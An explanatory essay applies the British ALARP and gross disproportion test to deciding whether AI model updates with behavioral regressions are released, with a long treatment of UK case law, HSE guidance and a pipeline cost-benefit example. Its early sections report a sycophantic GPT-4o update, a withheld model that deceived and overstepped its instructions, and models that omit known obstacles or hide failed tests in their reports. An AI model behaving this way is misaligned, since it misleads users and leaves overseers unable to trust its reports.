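# The ALARP principle and gross disproportion as a way to judge behavioral regressions in AI model updates

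## When a model update improves some things and worsens others

AI companies regularly replace the model behind a public product with a newer version, which usually does most things better and a few things worse. Developers then have to decide whether the losses are bad enough to hold the update back, and they have no settled rule for doing so. British safety law has one for physical risks, known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which engineers and regulators have applied for decades to railways, factories and power stations. Whether it could also apply to AI models depends on what goes wrong in an update. An episode at OpenAI in April 2025 is an unusually well-documented example.

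### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users. It also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's longer post-mortem of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected user reports that the chatbot had endorsed one person's decision to stop taking medication and insisted to another that they were a divine messenger.

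The cause lay in how OpenAI trains its models. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to favor responses that agree with them. The update also changed the handling of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

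OpenAI's review process did not stop the launch. Offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of test questions before any user sees it, generally looked good. A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, also looked good. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, and no deployment evaluation tracked flattery. The only warning came from expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to these impressions and launched the update. It has since described that decision as "the wrong call".

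By Sunday, April 27, early usage and user feedback showed the problem clearly. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) late that night. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, including problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to stop a release.

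The commitment does not mention ALARP or give a threshold for how much more deceptive a model would have to become before OpenAI held it back. It also does not state whether large improvements elsewhere could make up for the decline. Its wording is ambiguous, since the same item that promises to block launches also refers to "weighing" the signals. Georgetown Law listed the performance threshold for deployment among its open questions in July 2025. More than a year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the GPT-6 Astra model referred to a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use, again without giving a figure.

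### Sycophancy regressions and honesty regressions

A behavioral regression occurs when a model behaves worse in some way than the version it replaces. A model can be fairly sycophantic without showing a regression if its predecessor was just as sycophantic.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Researchers often study a narrow form that is easy to score, in which the model changes a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured this form in 13 open checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from five model families and found two behaviors with different origins. Every base model, meaning one not yet trained to be an assistant, already deferred to claims in the prompt. Capitulation, where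 the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint trained to be an assistant. Each of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o involved more of this later training, so each could have made capitulation worse.

An honesty regression is an increase in how often the model asserts things it has reason to think are false, or misleads by leaving things out. This can happen even when the user has expressed no opinion, as when a coding agent reports that a job is finished but omits that half the tests would not run. Dishonesty and sycophancy can coincide, for example when a model abandons a well-supported answer to please the user. But a model may also gush over a dull poem without saying anything false, or hide a failed test without being any more agreeable than its predecessor.

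Sycophancy and dishonesty also call for different tests. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as quoted by Georgetown Law, require the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, so a tester can detect sycophancy by repeating a question and changing only the opinion the user expresses. To detect dishonesty, the tester needs an independent record of what the model did or what information it was given. A good result on one test is therefore weak evidence about the other.

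In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI withheld one model with an honesty regression and released two others. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Withholding it meant giving up an expected benefit, as observers had anticipated a major improvement in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's own account that both models performed about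 as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

There may be a good reason for the difference. The decline in GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much larger, and that model also overstepped its instructions. But without a published rule, nobody outside the company can check whether the difference was justified.

### An absolute bar

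One simple rule is an absolute bar, which forbids any release with a given regression, whatever its benefits. Under a bar on increased sycophancy, for example, a developer could not release a new model until it was no more sycophantic than the old one.

The main argument for a bar is that, without one, the developer would decide whether an update's improvements justify its harms. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that developers have clear financial incentives to have the best model on the market, and considers it negligent to let a private company decide alone whether each new model is safe enough. Those incentives can influence any decision that requires judgment, and the pressure is greatest just before a launch. A bar leaves little room for judgment, and an outsider with the test results can check whether the developer kept to it. A bar also prevents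 slow decline. Without one, a developer that lets the rate of sycophantic answers rise by two percentage points in each of five updates ends up ten points worse, even though no single step looked alarming. Finally, the people who bear the harm had no say in the release, and someone being flattered by a chatbot will find it hard to notice that anything is wrong.

A bar blocks an update even when the decline is trivial or did not happen. Suppose a developer compares the old and new versions on 20 independent measures of behavior, and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of showing a decline by luck alone. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, even if the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Actual measurements can be less stable than that. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users who drift into delusional thinking,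 compared its own October tests of ChatGPT-5, run through the API, with results that others had obtained on the same benchmark in August. The pattern of good and bad behavior had completely reversed, while GPT-4o scored about the same both times. Chance or an unannounced change to the model could explain the reversal, and a developer applying a bar would have to approve or block the update without knowing which.

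The choice of measure also matters. In OpenAI's own targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report. The audit also found the newer model less sycophantic, but still counted nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn of conversation. Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy has grown over longer periods. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covered 102 models from 17 companies, counted how many considerations each offered for and against the user's initial leaning, and found no trend toward more sycophancy over time. But a Stanford study found that sycophancy was one of three known weaknesses that had grown, while nearly half of those it examined had faded, according to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian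 news report.

Bars can also conflict with each other. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopt a position because the user endorses it with how often they adopt one because a reliable source does. The two rates were correlated, at 0.90 among open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download). Making a model less sycophantic may therefore make it more stubborn, including when the user is right. If a developer sets one bar for sycophancy and another for willingness to accept valid corrections, the changes needed to meet the first could cause the model to fail the second.

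A defender of the bar can reply that small declines should fall within a margin of tolerance. This seems right, but the margin needs a justification. The natural way to set it would be to weigh the declines against the update's benefits, which a bar leaves out.

### Equal weighing

Equal weighing is ordinary cost-benefit comparison. The developer takes a precaution, such as another round of training, a delay, or cancelling the update, only if the harm it would prevent outweighs what users and the developer would lose by it. Otherwise the developer releases the update.

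The best argument for this rule is that holding back an update also hurts people, even though they can't be identified. A model that gives better answers about medicines or makes fewer mistakes in code does some good every day it is in use, and a bar gives that good no weight. Equal weighing counts a harm the same whether it comes from releasing or from waiting. It is also consistent, and a decision-maker who departs from it will sometimes have to justify choosing an option that, by their own estimates, leaves people worse off overall.

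Equal weighing troubles people because many small gains can outweigh a serious harm. In an invented example, an update makes ChatGPT slightly more pleasant for 500 million weekly users, and the improvement is worth one cent a week to each of them, or $5 million in total. The same update leads 100 people a week to seriously harm themselves, which an analyst values at $40,000 per person, or $4 million, so the update passes. If the improvement were worth half a cent, the total would be $2.5 million and the update would fail. The decision to accept harm to 100 people a week therefore depends on a half-cent difference that no one can measure. Even someone who accepts the arithmetic may doubt that such a small benefit, however many people enjoy it, should count against serious harm to a person.

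Equal weighing also has a practical problem. Benefits such as user approval show up in an A/B test within days, but a person who quietly stops taking medication does not appear in it. In April 2025 OpenAI had plenty of evidence for the update's benefits, but only a few testers' unease as a sign of harm. This was a failure of estimation rather than of equal weighing itself, and a careful analyst would have put some figure on the unease. A bar on sycophancy would not have helped much either, because the company had no sycophancy test to trigger it.

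### ALARP as a third rule

ALARP sits somewhere between the two. Under British safety law the duty-holder, meaning the person or organization that creates a risk, must take every available precaution unless its cost in money, time and trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a café has a steep cellar staircase with no handrail. A rail costs £300, and the owner puts the value of the falls it would prevent at £200. Under equal weighing the owner leaves the rail off. Under ALARP the owner fits it, because £300 is more than £200 but not grossly more. Rebuilding the whole staircase for £40,000 to remove the same risk would be grossly disproportionate, so the owner may leave the stairs as they are. An absolute bar would keep the cellar shut until nobody could fall. (The figures are invented, and the doctrine also has an upper limit beyond which a risk is ruled out whatever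 the cost of avoiding it.)

The handrail example shows both the appeal and the oddity of the rule. The owner knowingly spends £300 to gain £200 worth of safety, and an advocate of equal weighing will want to know why. An AI developer that favored safety in the same way would delay or retrain some updates whose estimated benefits exceed their estimated harms, while still releasing others despite a small decline. There is no public record of a developer applying ALARP to such regressions. When an update makes a model more sycophantic or less honest, ALARP may offer a workable middle course between an absolute bar and equal weighing, or it may only move the disagreement to what counts as "grossly" disproportionate.

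## What "reasonably practicable" means in British law

British law requires risks to be reduced so far as is "reasonably practicable", a phrase the main safety statute does not define. Judges worked out its meaning, mostly in cases about mine accidents. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

A colliery timberman was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side fell and killed him. The rock contained a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the material around it, and inspection would not have revealed it. The road was only 400 yards long, and about half of it already had supports, though not the part that fell.

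His widow sued the National Coal Board, which owned the nation's mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the roof and sides of every such road to be secure. An owner who broke this rule could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach.

Gilles (2002), in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law*, sets out the arguments on each side. The Board argued that nothing had marked this road out as dangerous, so if the law required full supports here, it required them along every road in every mine, and the cost would be "an altogether impossible burden". The widow's lawyers replied that cost was irrelevant and that the court should not even hear evidence about the price of labor and timber. They argued that the defense covered unforeseen accidents and interference by outsiders, and that an employer who had left out supports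 to save money could not use it. The trial judge sided with the Board.

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed his decision. All three judges accepted, against the widow's lawyers, that a disproportionate cost could be a defense. But the Board lost because it had not produced adequate evidence of what the supports would have cost or how much risk they would have removed. Its officials had "never applied their minds" to whether they could reasonably support this road, according to a law-report summary, CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017). Lord Justice Tucker described a defense that might have worked, but for which the Board had offered no evidence. It could have shown that it had a plan to secure all the roads it had inherited, that some areas had priority, and that it could not reasonably have reached this pit before the accident.

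### Asquith's test, element by element

Lawyers and regulators still quote the formula in Lord Justice Asquith's judgment in *Edwards*. He began by calling "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", which means an owner may leave out some precautions that could be taken. Parliament has also written stricter duties. Some have no qualification, and others apply "so far as practicable", without the word "reasonably". Lord Diplock held in a 1974 case that a duty of the latter kind required every physically practicable step, however much it cost. An employer can therefore plead cost only if the duty includes the word "reasonably".

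Next, the owner has to make a "computation", though a less exact one than the word suggests. Asquith took the idea from Lord Atkin's judgment in *Coltness Iron v Sharp* (1938), where an engineer had taken the guard off a machine to repair and test it, and another worker caught his hand in the moving parts. Atkin thought, without calculating anything, that other protection would have been out of proportion for the few minutes involved. The trial judge, who also made no calculation, had thought that a couple of trestles or planks would have been enough.

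The owner must make this computation before the accident, so a court asks what the owner knew or should have known at the time. A later death does not prove that the missing precaution was worth taking.

The "quantum of risk" goes on one side of the scale. Asquith was unsure what this included. Later in 1949 he held, in a negligence case about a one-eyed mechanic who had no goggles, that an employer need consider only how likely an injury was, not how much worse it would be for this man. The House of Lords unanimously rejected that view, and the regulator's guidance now defines risk as the likelihood of harm and its effect.

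The other side of the comparison is the sacrifice, meaning the money, time and trouble that the precaution would take. The employer's wealth does not count. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Howe* (1999) that if a struggling company could take less care, its employees would face more danger than those of a large one. Elliott and Appleby, two lawyers who criticize the prevailing test, quote the judgment at length.

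The judges in *Edwards* disagreed about how much the comparison of risk and cost should include. Lord Justice Asquith thought it should cover all the Board's roads, because nobody could predict where a glassy slant would be. Singleton considered only the road where the man died, and Tucker looked mainly at that road but was willing to consider the owner's wider obligations. The choice can make a precaution look cheap or ruinously expensive. But the widow's lawyers pointed out that an owner who counts the cost of propping every road must also count the safety of every miner who uses them.

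The owner may leave out the precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two sides, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". A cost somewhat higher than the benefit is not enough. The regulator gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would plainly be proportionate. Most decisions fall between these, and the margin is not fixed. Tucker said in *Edwards* that cost should carry less weight as the risk grows, and the regulator takes the same view. (Some have since put figures on the margin.)

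Finally, the burden of proof is on the defendant. The Board had to show that the supports would not have been worth the money, and the widow did not have to prove anything on that point.

### Marshall v Gotham

Five years later, in *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords decided a very similar case the other way. A piece of roof had fallen and killed a worker in a gypsum mine. Miners checked each area by eye and then tapped the roof with a long-handled hammer, because unsound sections made a different noise. This roof had "slickenside", a rare fault that neither method could detect. Supporting every roof with timber would have been too expensive for the mine to stay open, and both sides accepted that it was not reasonably practicable. They disagreed about hydraulic props, which the company started using near the site after the accident. The trial judge held that it should have used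 them earlier.

The Lords disagreed. Lord Reid gave four reasons: the danger was very rare, the props would have involved considerable though not prohibitive trouble and expense, they would not have given complete protection, and they might have given the miners a false sense of security. Lord Oaksey noted that the mine had gone 20 years without a case of slickenside. The company's use of the props afterward did not prove that it should have used them earlier.

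The Board in *Edwards* had a harder case to make than the company in *Marshall*. Glassy slants were rare, but people had seen them in that road, and half of it had supports, which showed that the work was feasible. The company in *Marshall* also had evidence for its side of the scale, and the Board did not.

Lord Keith agreed that the company should win but could not accept that an employer's liability should depend solely on the proportion between the risk and the sacrifice. The other judges did weigh the two but, as Elliott and Appleby point out, none used the words "gross disproportion". Lord Oaksey asked only whether the precautions were "disproportionate". Lord Reid said he agreed with Asquith, but also that a practicable precaution must be taken "unless in all the circumstances that would be unreasonable". *Marshall* is therefore good authority for weighing cost against risk, but weaker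 authority on how far the cost must outweigh the risk.

### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which still governs British workplaces. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 gives employers a duty, with the same qualification, to other people their work may affect. According to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, the old mining cases still influence how lawyers understand the phrase. But those cases were civil claims for compensation, and breaching the 1974 Act is a crime. Since 2009, courts have been able to imprison individuals for up to two years for breaching the main duties.

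In a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove every part of its case beyond reasonable doubt. But under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, once the prosecution has shown that an employer exposed people to a risk, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more "than was in fact done". The employer need only show that this is more likely than not. Lawyers writing in SHP (2023), a safety magazine, say that clients often ask after an accident whether they did enough, and that they tell these clients to start with section 40.

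The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. In *Latimer v A.E.C.* (1953), a negligence case, the injured worker carried it. A storm had flooded a large factory and left an oily film on the floor. The employer spread its entire stock of sawdust, about three tons, but could not cover every area, and a night-shift worker slipped and crushed his ankle. The trial judge held that the employer should have closed all or part of the factory. The House of Lords disagreed. It thought the danger too small to justify closing, and several judges, including Asquith, by then a Law Lord, added that nobody had given evidence of how much disruption a closure would have caused. That gap counted against the worker, whereas a similar gap in *Edwards* had counted against the Board, because the Board had to prove that the precaution cost too much.

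Putting the burden of proof on the duty-holder makes sense because the duty-holder usually knows what a precaution would cost and why it left the precaution out. The burden also gives the duty-holder a reason to investigate and keep records before anything goes wrong. But a court may convict an employer that had done enough but cannot prove it. In February 1975 a member of Parliament asked the government to move the burden back to the prosecution. Harold Walker refused on the government's behalf, saying that defendants in these cases "will already have considered" what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, 1975). That assumption fits poorly with *Edwards*, where the officials had not considered it, although their failure to do so is a good reason for the rule.

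### Why engineers say ALARP

The statutory phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" is usually shortened to SFAIRP. Risk specialists prefer ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the regulator that enforces much of the 1974 Act. Its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, treats the two terms as interchangeable except in formal legal documents, which need the statutory wording.

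The two phrases describe the same test. SFAIRP qualifies a duty by setting how far an employer must go, and ALARP describes the risk that remains once the employer has gone that far. Engineers estimate levels of risk and compare them between designs, which is probably why ALARP suits them better. The phrase can mislead, though, because no level of risk is ALARP in itself. A small risk fails the test if a cheap and effective precaution is still available, while a larger one can pass if every remaining precaution would cost far too much.

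### Commission v United Kingdom

The clearest legal contest between an absolute duty and a qualified one is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", and did not mention the phrase "reasonably practicable". The European Commission argued that Britain had weakened the duty by adding it. The Commission first complained formally in 1997 and brought the case in 2005.

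The Commission accepted only the exceptions in the directive itself. Governments could limit employers' responsibility for unforeseeable circumstances beyond their control, and for exceptional events whose consequences no amount of care could have avoided. Neither exception covered an employer who could have prevented an accident but found the precaution too expensive. The Commission also cited the directive's preamble, according to which safety should not be subordinated to "purely economic considerations". It added that the British and Irish delegations had asked for a "reasonably practicable" clause during the negotiations but did not get one.

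Britain replied that the directive required employers to provide a safe workplace, but not to guarantee that nobody would ever be hurt, and that it let each country choose the form of liability. British employers were automatically liable under criminal law unless they could show gross disproportion, a narrow defense in which courts ignored their financial position. Britain added that criminal penalties deter employers better than compensation claims, because employers can insure against the claims. It also pointed to its record of few workplace accidents.

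The disagreement was narrower than it looked. The Commission conceded that employers did not have to eliminate all risk, and that some risks were too small to require any precautions. But it wanted the employer to still be responsible if an accident happened. This is no-fault liability, which differs from the absolute bar described earlier because it would have let the activity continue.

The Court dismissed the action on June 14, 2007. It found that the directive imposed a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, and that its list of permitted exceptions did not imply that employers were liable without fault for everything else. The failure of the British and Irish request did not change this. Negotiators had suggested the clause because courts in common-law countries would read an absolute duty literally.

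The remaining question was whether the British wording reduced the precautions an employer had to take. The Court said this depended on what precautions the directive required, and that the Commission had not explained its view of that clearly enough. The Commission had to prove an infringement and had not done so.

So Britain kept its clause, but the Court did not endorse the gross disproportion test or rule that cost may limit safety. *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (ETUI-REHS, 2007), a report of European trade unions' reaction, reads too much into the ruling when it says the Court accepted that financial considerations can limit the employer's duty. *The Oracle has spoken* (Stewart, 2007), a commentary for Scottish lawyers, complains of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity", which seems fair.

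### The precaution as the default

HSE tells its staff that ALARP means taking a precaution by default and justifying any decision to leave it out, not balancing costs and benefits.

Gross disproportion and the burden of proof support this default in different ways. In the earlier café example, the owner had to fit the handrail because its cost was not grossly disproportionate. Now suppose that the owner never asked the price and doesn't know how many falls a rail would prevent, so there are no figures to compare. If a prosecutor shows that the stairs were dangerous, the owner will probably still be convicted, because the owner has to prove that a rail was not reasonably practicable and has no evidence.

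The burden of proof also has a firmer legal basis than the word "gross", because it is in the statute. "Gross" comes from a single judgment in *Edwards*, and in 2011 a Supreme Court judge called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording. If the courts dropped the word, employers would still have to justify leaving out a precaution, though a smaller excess of cost over benefit might be enough.

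The default applies only once someone has established a risk. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to show that delaying its GPT-4o update to build a test for flattery was grossly disproportionate to the risk, but only if the testers' unease had been enough to establish that risk.

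## How the gross disproportion test is calculated

Engineers and regulators often turn the gross disproportion test into a ratio. A duty-holder may leave out a precaution only if

C / B > D

Here C is the net cost of the precaution, B is the value in money of the harm it would prevent, and D is the disproportion factor. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views from the files of the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), gives the rule in this form. In the café example, C / B was £300 / £200, or 1.5, for the handrail and £40,000 / £200, or 200, for the new staircase. With any D from 1.5 up to just under 200, the rule requires the handrail but not the staircase.

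If D is 1, cost and benefit count equally, so the owner must take a precaution only when it is worth at least what it costs. If D has no limit, the owner must take every possible precaution, whatever the cost. That would include stopping the activity if nothing else removed the last of the risk, so an absolute bar is roughly the extreme case of the same formula. ALARP needs a D between the two. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors of sites that hold dangerous chemicals, says that a value below 1 would imply a bias against safety.

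Most duty-holders never do this calculation. According to HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis, a simple comparison is often enough, and a calculation cannot be the only argument for leaving out a precaution. Working through the formula is still useful because it shows which inputs the answer depends on.

### What the harm is worth

To find B, an analyst multiplies the number of deaths a precaution should prevent by the value of preventing a fatality. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives the current value as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About £1,694,000 of this is the human cost, meaning the loss of life and quality of life. The other £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output, medical care and legal work.

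HSE's value for preventing a death applies to small reductions in risk spread over many people. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people. On average it prevents one death a year, and at HSE's figure, the reduction is worth £22.64 per person. HM Treasury's *Managing risks to the public* (2005) says analysts can estimate part of such a benefit from what people are willing to pay for lower risk. It also says its guidance is not meant for deciding what to do for a specific, known individual.

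Older documents use lower figures. HSE's benchmark was about £1 million in 2001, taken from government appraisals of new road schemes, and about £1.65 million in 2008. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) adjusts the 2001 figure for retail price inflation and gives pipeline operators the result, about £2.5 million, as a minimum. The difference between £2.26 million and £2.5 million will seldom change a decision. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared the costs and benefits of 57 lifesaving programs and found that, within a broad range, the value assigned to averting a death usually did not change the policy conclusions.

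B can also include avoided harm short of death. HSE values an injury that keeps someone off work for seven days or more at £45,600, so about 50 of these count as much as one death. Avoided evacuations, food bans and restrictions on land use count too. The analyst must then subtract any new risk that the precaution creates. If a company stores a dangerous chemical in drums instead of one large tank, its neighbors are safer, but the workers who change the drums are in more danger.

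### What the precaution costs

C includes the cost of installing, operating and maintaining the precaution, training people to use it, and business lost while the plant is shut, according to slides from UKOPA (2006). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which enforces the same duty at nuclear sites, also allows lost profit to be counted. But ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* warns against overstating the cost. If a power station was going to shut for maintenance anyway and the new work adds a week, only the profit lost in that extra week counts.

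Some precautions also save the duty-holder money, and HSE's principles require the analyst to subtract these savings from the cost. Adding them to the benefit instead can change the verdict. Suppose a precaution costs £100,000, prevents harm worth £20,000 and saves the company £40,000 in repairs. Subtracting the saving from the cost gives a cost-to-benefit ratio of 60 / 20, or 3. Adding it to the benefit gives 100 / 60, or about 1.7. With a D of 2, the company may leave the precaution out under the first method but must take it under the second. With a D of 1, the two methods always give the same verdict, because both then depend on whether the cost is more than the harm prevented plus the savings, which here means whether £100,000 is more than £60,000.

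HSE's documents differ on this point, since the COMAH circular lists avoided insurance premiums and property losses among the benefits. Subtracting them from the cost makes more sense, because D is meant to give extra weight to people's safety, not to a company's repair bills.

### Discounting and sensitivity analysis

Costs and benefits often arrive at different times. For example, a company may pay this year for a wall that protects people for decades. Analysts account for this by discounting, which gives less weight to sums further in the future. HSE discounts both costs and safety benefits at the Treasury's rate of 3.5 percent a year. But it also assumes that people will value safety about 2 percent more each year as living standards rise, so the effective rate for safety benefits is 1.5 percent. A cost of £1,000 in 20 years' time therefore counts as £503 today, while a safety benefit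 that arrives at the same time and is worth £1,000 at today's values counts as £742. HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis* applies the same two rates to HSE's own proposals for changing the rules on accident reporting.

The lower rate for safety reduces the ratio, which favors precautions. Discounting overall still counts against a precaution that a company must pay for immediately, because it reduces the value of the later benefits but not the cost.

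Since many inputs are guesses, HSE expects duty-holders to do a sensitivity analysis, changing one or more assumptions to see whether the answer changes. This is especially so if they are using the calculation to argue against a precaution. The accident frequency usually deserves the most attention. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular from HSE's division for hazardous installations, puts the uncertainty in such estimates at a factor of ten or more in either direction.

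### Where the factors come from

The best-known values of D come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. HSE's submission to the inquiry, which it dates to 1987, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested about 2 where the risk was low and about 10 where it was high. ONR repeated these numbers in its October 2025 guide and attributes them to John Locke, a former Director General of HSE. Neither regulator's guide explains how Locke arrived at them.

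HSE's two circulars turned the numbers into a sliding scale. The HID circular set the factor at 1 or more, and possibly 2 or more, for risks close to the broadly acceptable level, and at least 10 at the boundary with intolerable risk. Inspectors had to use their professional judgment in between. The COMAH circular said only that a value of 10 "has been suggested", and called the way the factor rises with risk "still unclear". It also allowed inspectors to raise the factor near a hospital, or where many children or elderly people lived, because these people are harder to evacuate and may be more vulnerable.

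HSE now marks both circulars as withdrawn, so the scale of 1 to 10 can't be cited as its current policy. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis give the Sizewell numbers only as rules of thumb and leave each case to judgment. No court has set a factor either.

Other organizations have set their own rules. UKOPA recommends a limit of 10 to pipeline operators that have not already set one. Ireland's energy regulator requires a factor of at least 2 and a robust justification for anything below 10. It values a prevented death at €3.1 million or more.

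### A pipeline example

UKOPA's 2026 guide applies the method to two high-pressure pipelines, using fictional figures but the steps an operator would follow. Both pipelines pose enough risk that the operator must consider further precautions. One runs through a suburb, where the operator could add patrols or lay protective slabs over 100 meters of pipe. The other is in the countryside, where it could lay slabs over 300 meters or replace that stretch with thicker pipe.

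| Precaution | Cost per year | Casualties prevented per year | Cost per casualty prevented | Ratio (C / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb: extra patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | £10.23 million | 4.1 |
| Suburb: slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | £8.58 million | 3.4 |
| Countryside: slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | £25.35 million | 10.1 |
| Countryside: thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | £62.28 million | 24.9 |

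For the slabs in the suburb, UKOPA multiplies the yearly frequency of each way the pipe could fail by the number of people it would kill or permanently injure, then adds up the results. Without slabs, the total is 0.000441 casualties a year, or one about every 2,300 years. Slabs lower it to 0.0000768, or one about every 13,000 years. The difference is 0.000364 casualties a year. At £2.5 million per casualty, B is about £910 a year. The slabs cost £125,000 and should last 40 years, so C is £3,125 a year. The ratio is £3,125 / £910, or 3.4.

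If costs and benefits were weighed equally, the operator would leave the slabs out, since they cost more than three times what they are worth. But UKOPA's limit is 10 times, so the cost is not grossly disproportionate, and the pipeline fails the ALARP test without them.

The patrols also pass, with a ratio of 4.1. UKOPA leaves open whether the operator should choose one precaution or both, but its figures allow a comparison. Slabs cost £425 a year more than patrols and prevent a further 0.0001 casualties, worth £250. That is a ratio of only 1.7, so the operator can't choose patrols alone just because they are cheaper. Adding patrols to the slabs would cost another £2,700 a year. If the patrols removed about 60 percent of the remaining risk, the same share as they would have removed of the original risk, they would prevent harm worth about £115 a year, a ratio of about 23. On these numbers,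 the operator should lay the slabs and may leave out the patrols.

The estimated accident frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten. If accidents are ten times rarer, the slabs prevent only £91 of harm a year, the ratio rises to 34, and the operator may leave them out. If accidents are ten times more common, the slabs prevent £9,100 of harm a year, the ratio falls to 0.34, and the slabs would be required even if costs and benefits were weighed equally. A D of 10 therefore does not protect the decision against a tenfold error, which HSE considers ordinary. The slabs stop being compulsory once the true frequency is about a third of the estimate. If D fell with the risk, as it did in HSE's circulars, the error would affect the decision even more, because rarer accidents would also lower the limit.

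The slabs in the countryside show how much smaller choices can matter. UKOPA treats their ratio of 10.1 as borderline and tells the operator to check that its assumptions are cautious before deciding against the slabs. But the guide divides the capital cost by 40 years and does not discount the benefits. Applying HSE's effective rate of 1.5 percent raises the ratio to about 13.5, which no longer looks borderline. Reporting a ratio to one decimal place therefore gives a false impression of accuracy.

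### Reasons for a factor above 1

An advocate of equal weighing will ask why the operator should spend £3,125 a year on £910 worth of safety. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve this apparent conflict between ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Part of the conflict between ALARP and cost-benefit analysis is about terminology. In a later summary of *ALARP and CBA all in the same game* (Ale, Hartford and Slater, 2015), Ale points out that people use "cost-benefit analysis" both for a method of evaluating costs and benefits and for the principle that the two should balance. ALARP is compatible with the method, which UKOPA uses throughout its guide. It conflicts only with the principle, which amounts to setting D at 1.

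Uncertainty is one reason to set D higher. HSE's HID circular warned that a ratio of 2 may not be significantly different from 1 once an inspector allows for errors in the estimates. Overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out when the uncertainty is tenfold. Suppose the true accident frequency is equally likely to be a tenth of the estimate, equal to it, or ten times as high. The average is then 3.7 times the estimate. On that average, the slabs in the suburb would prevent harm worth about £3,370 a year, which is more than they cost, so someone who weighs costs and benefits equally would also lay them after accounting for the uncertainty.

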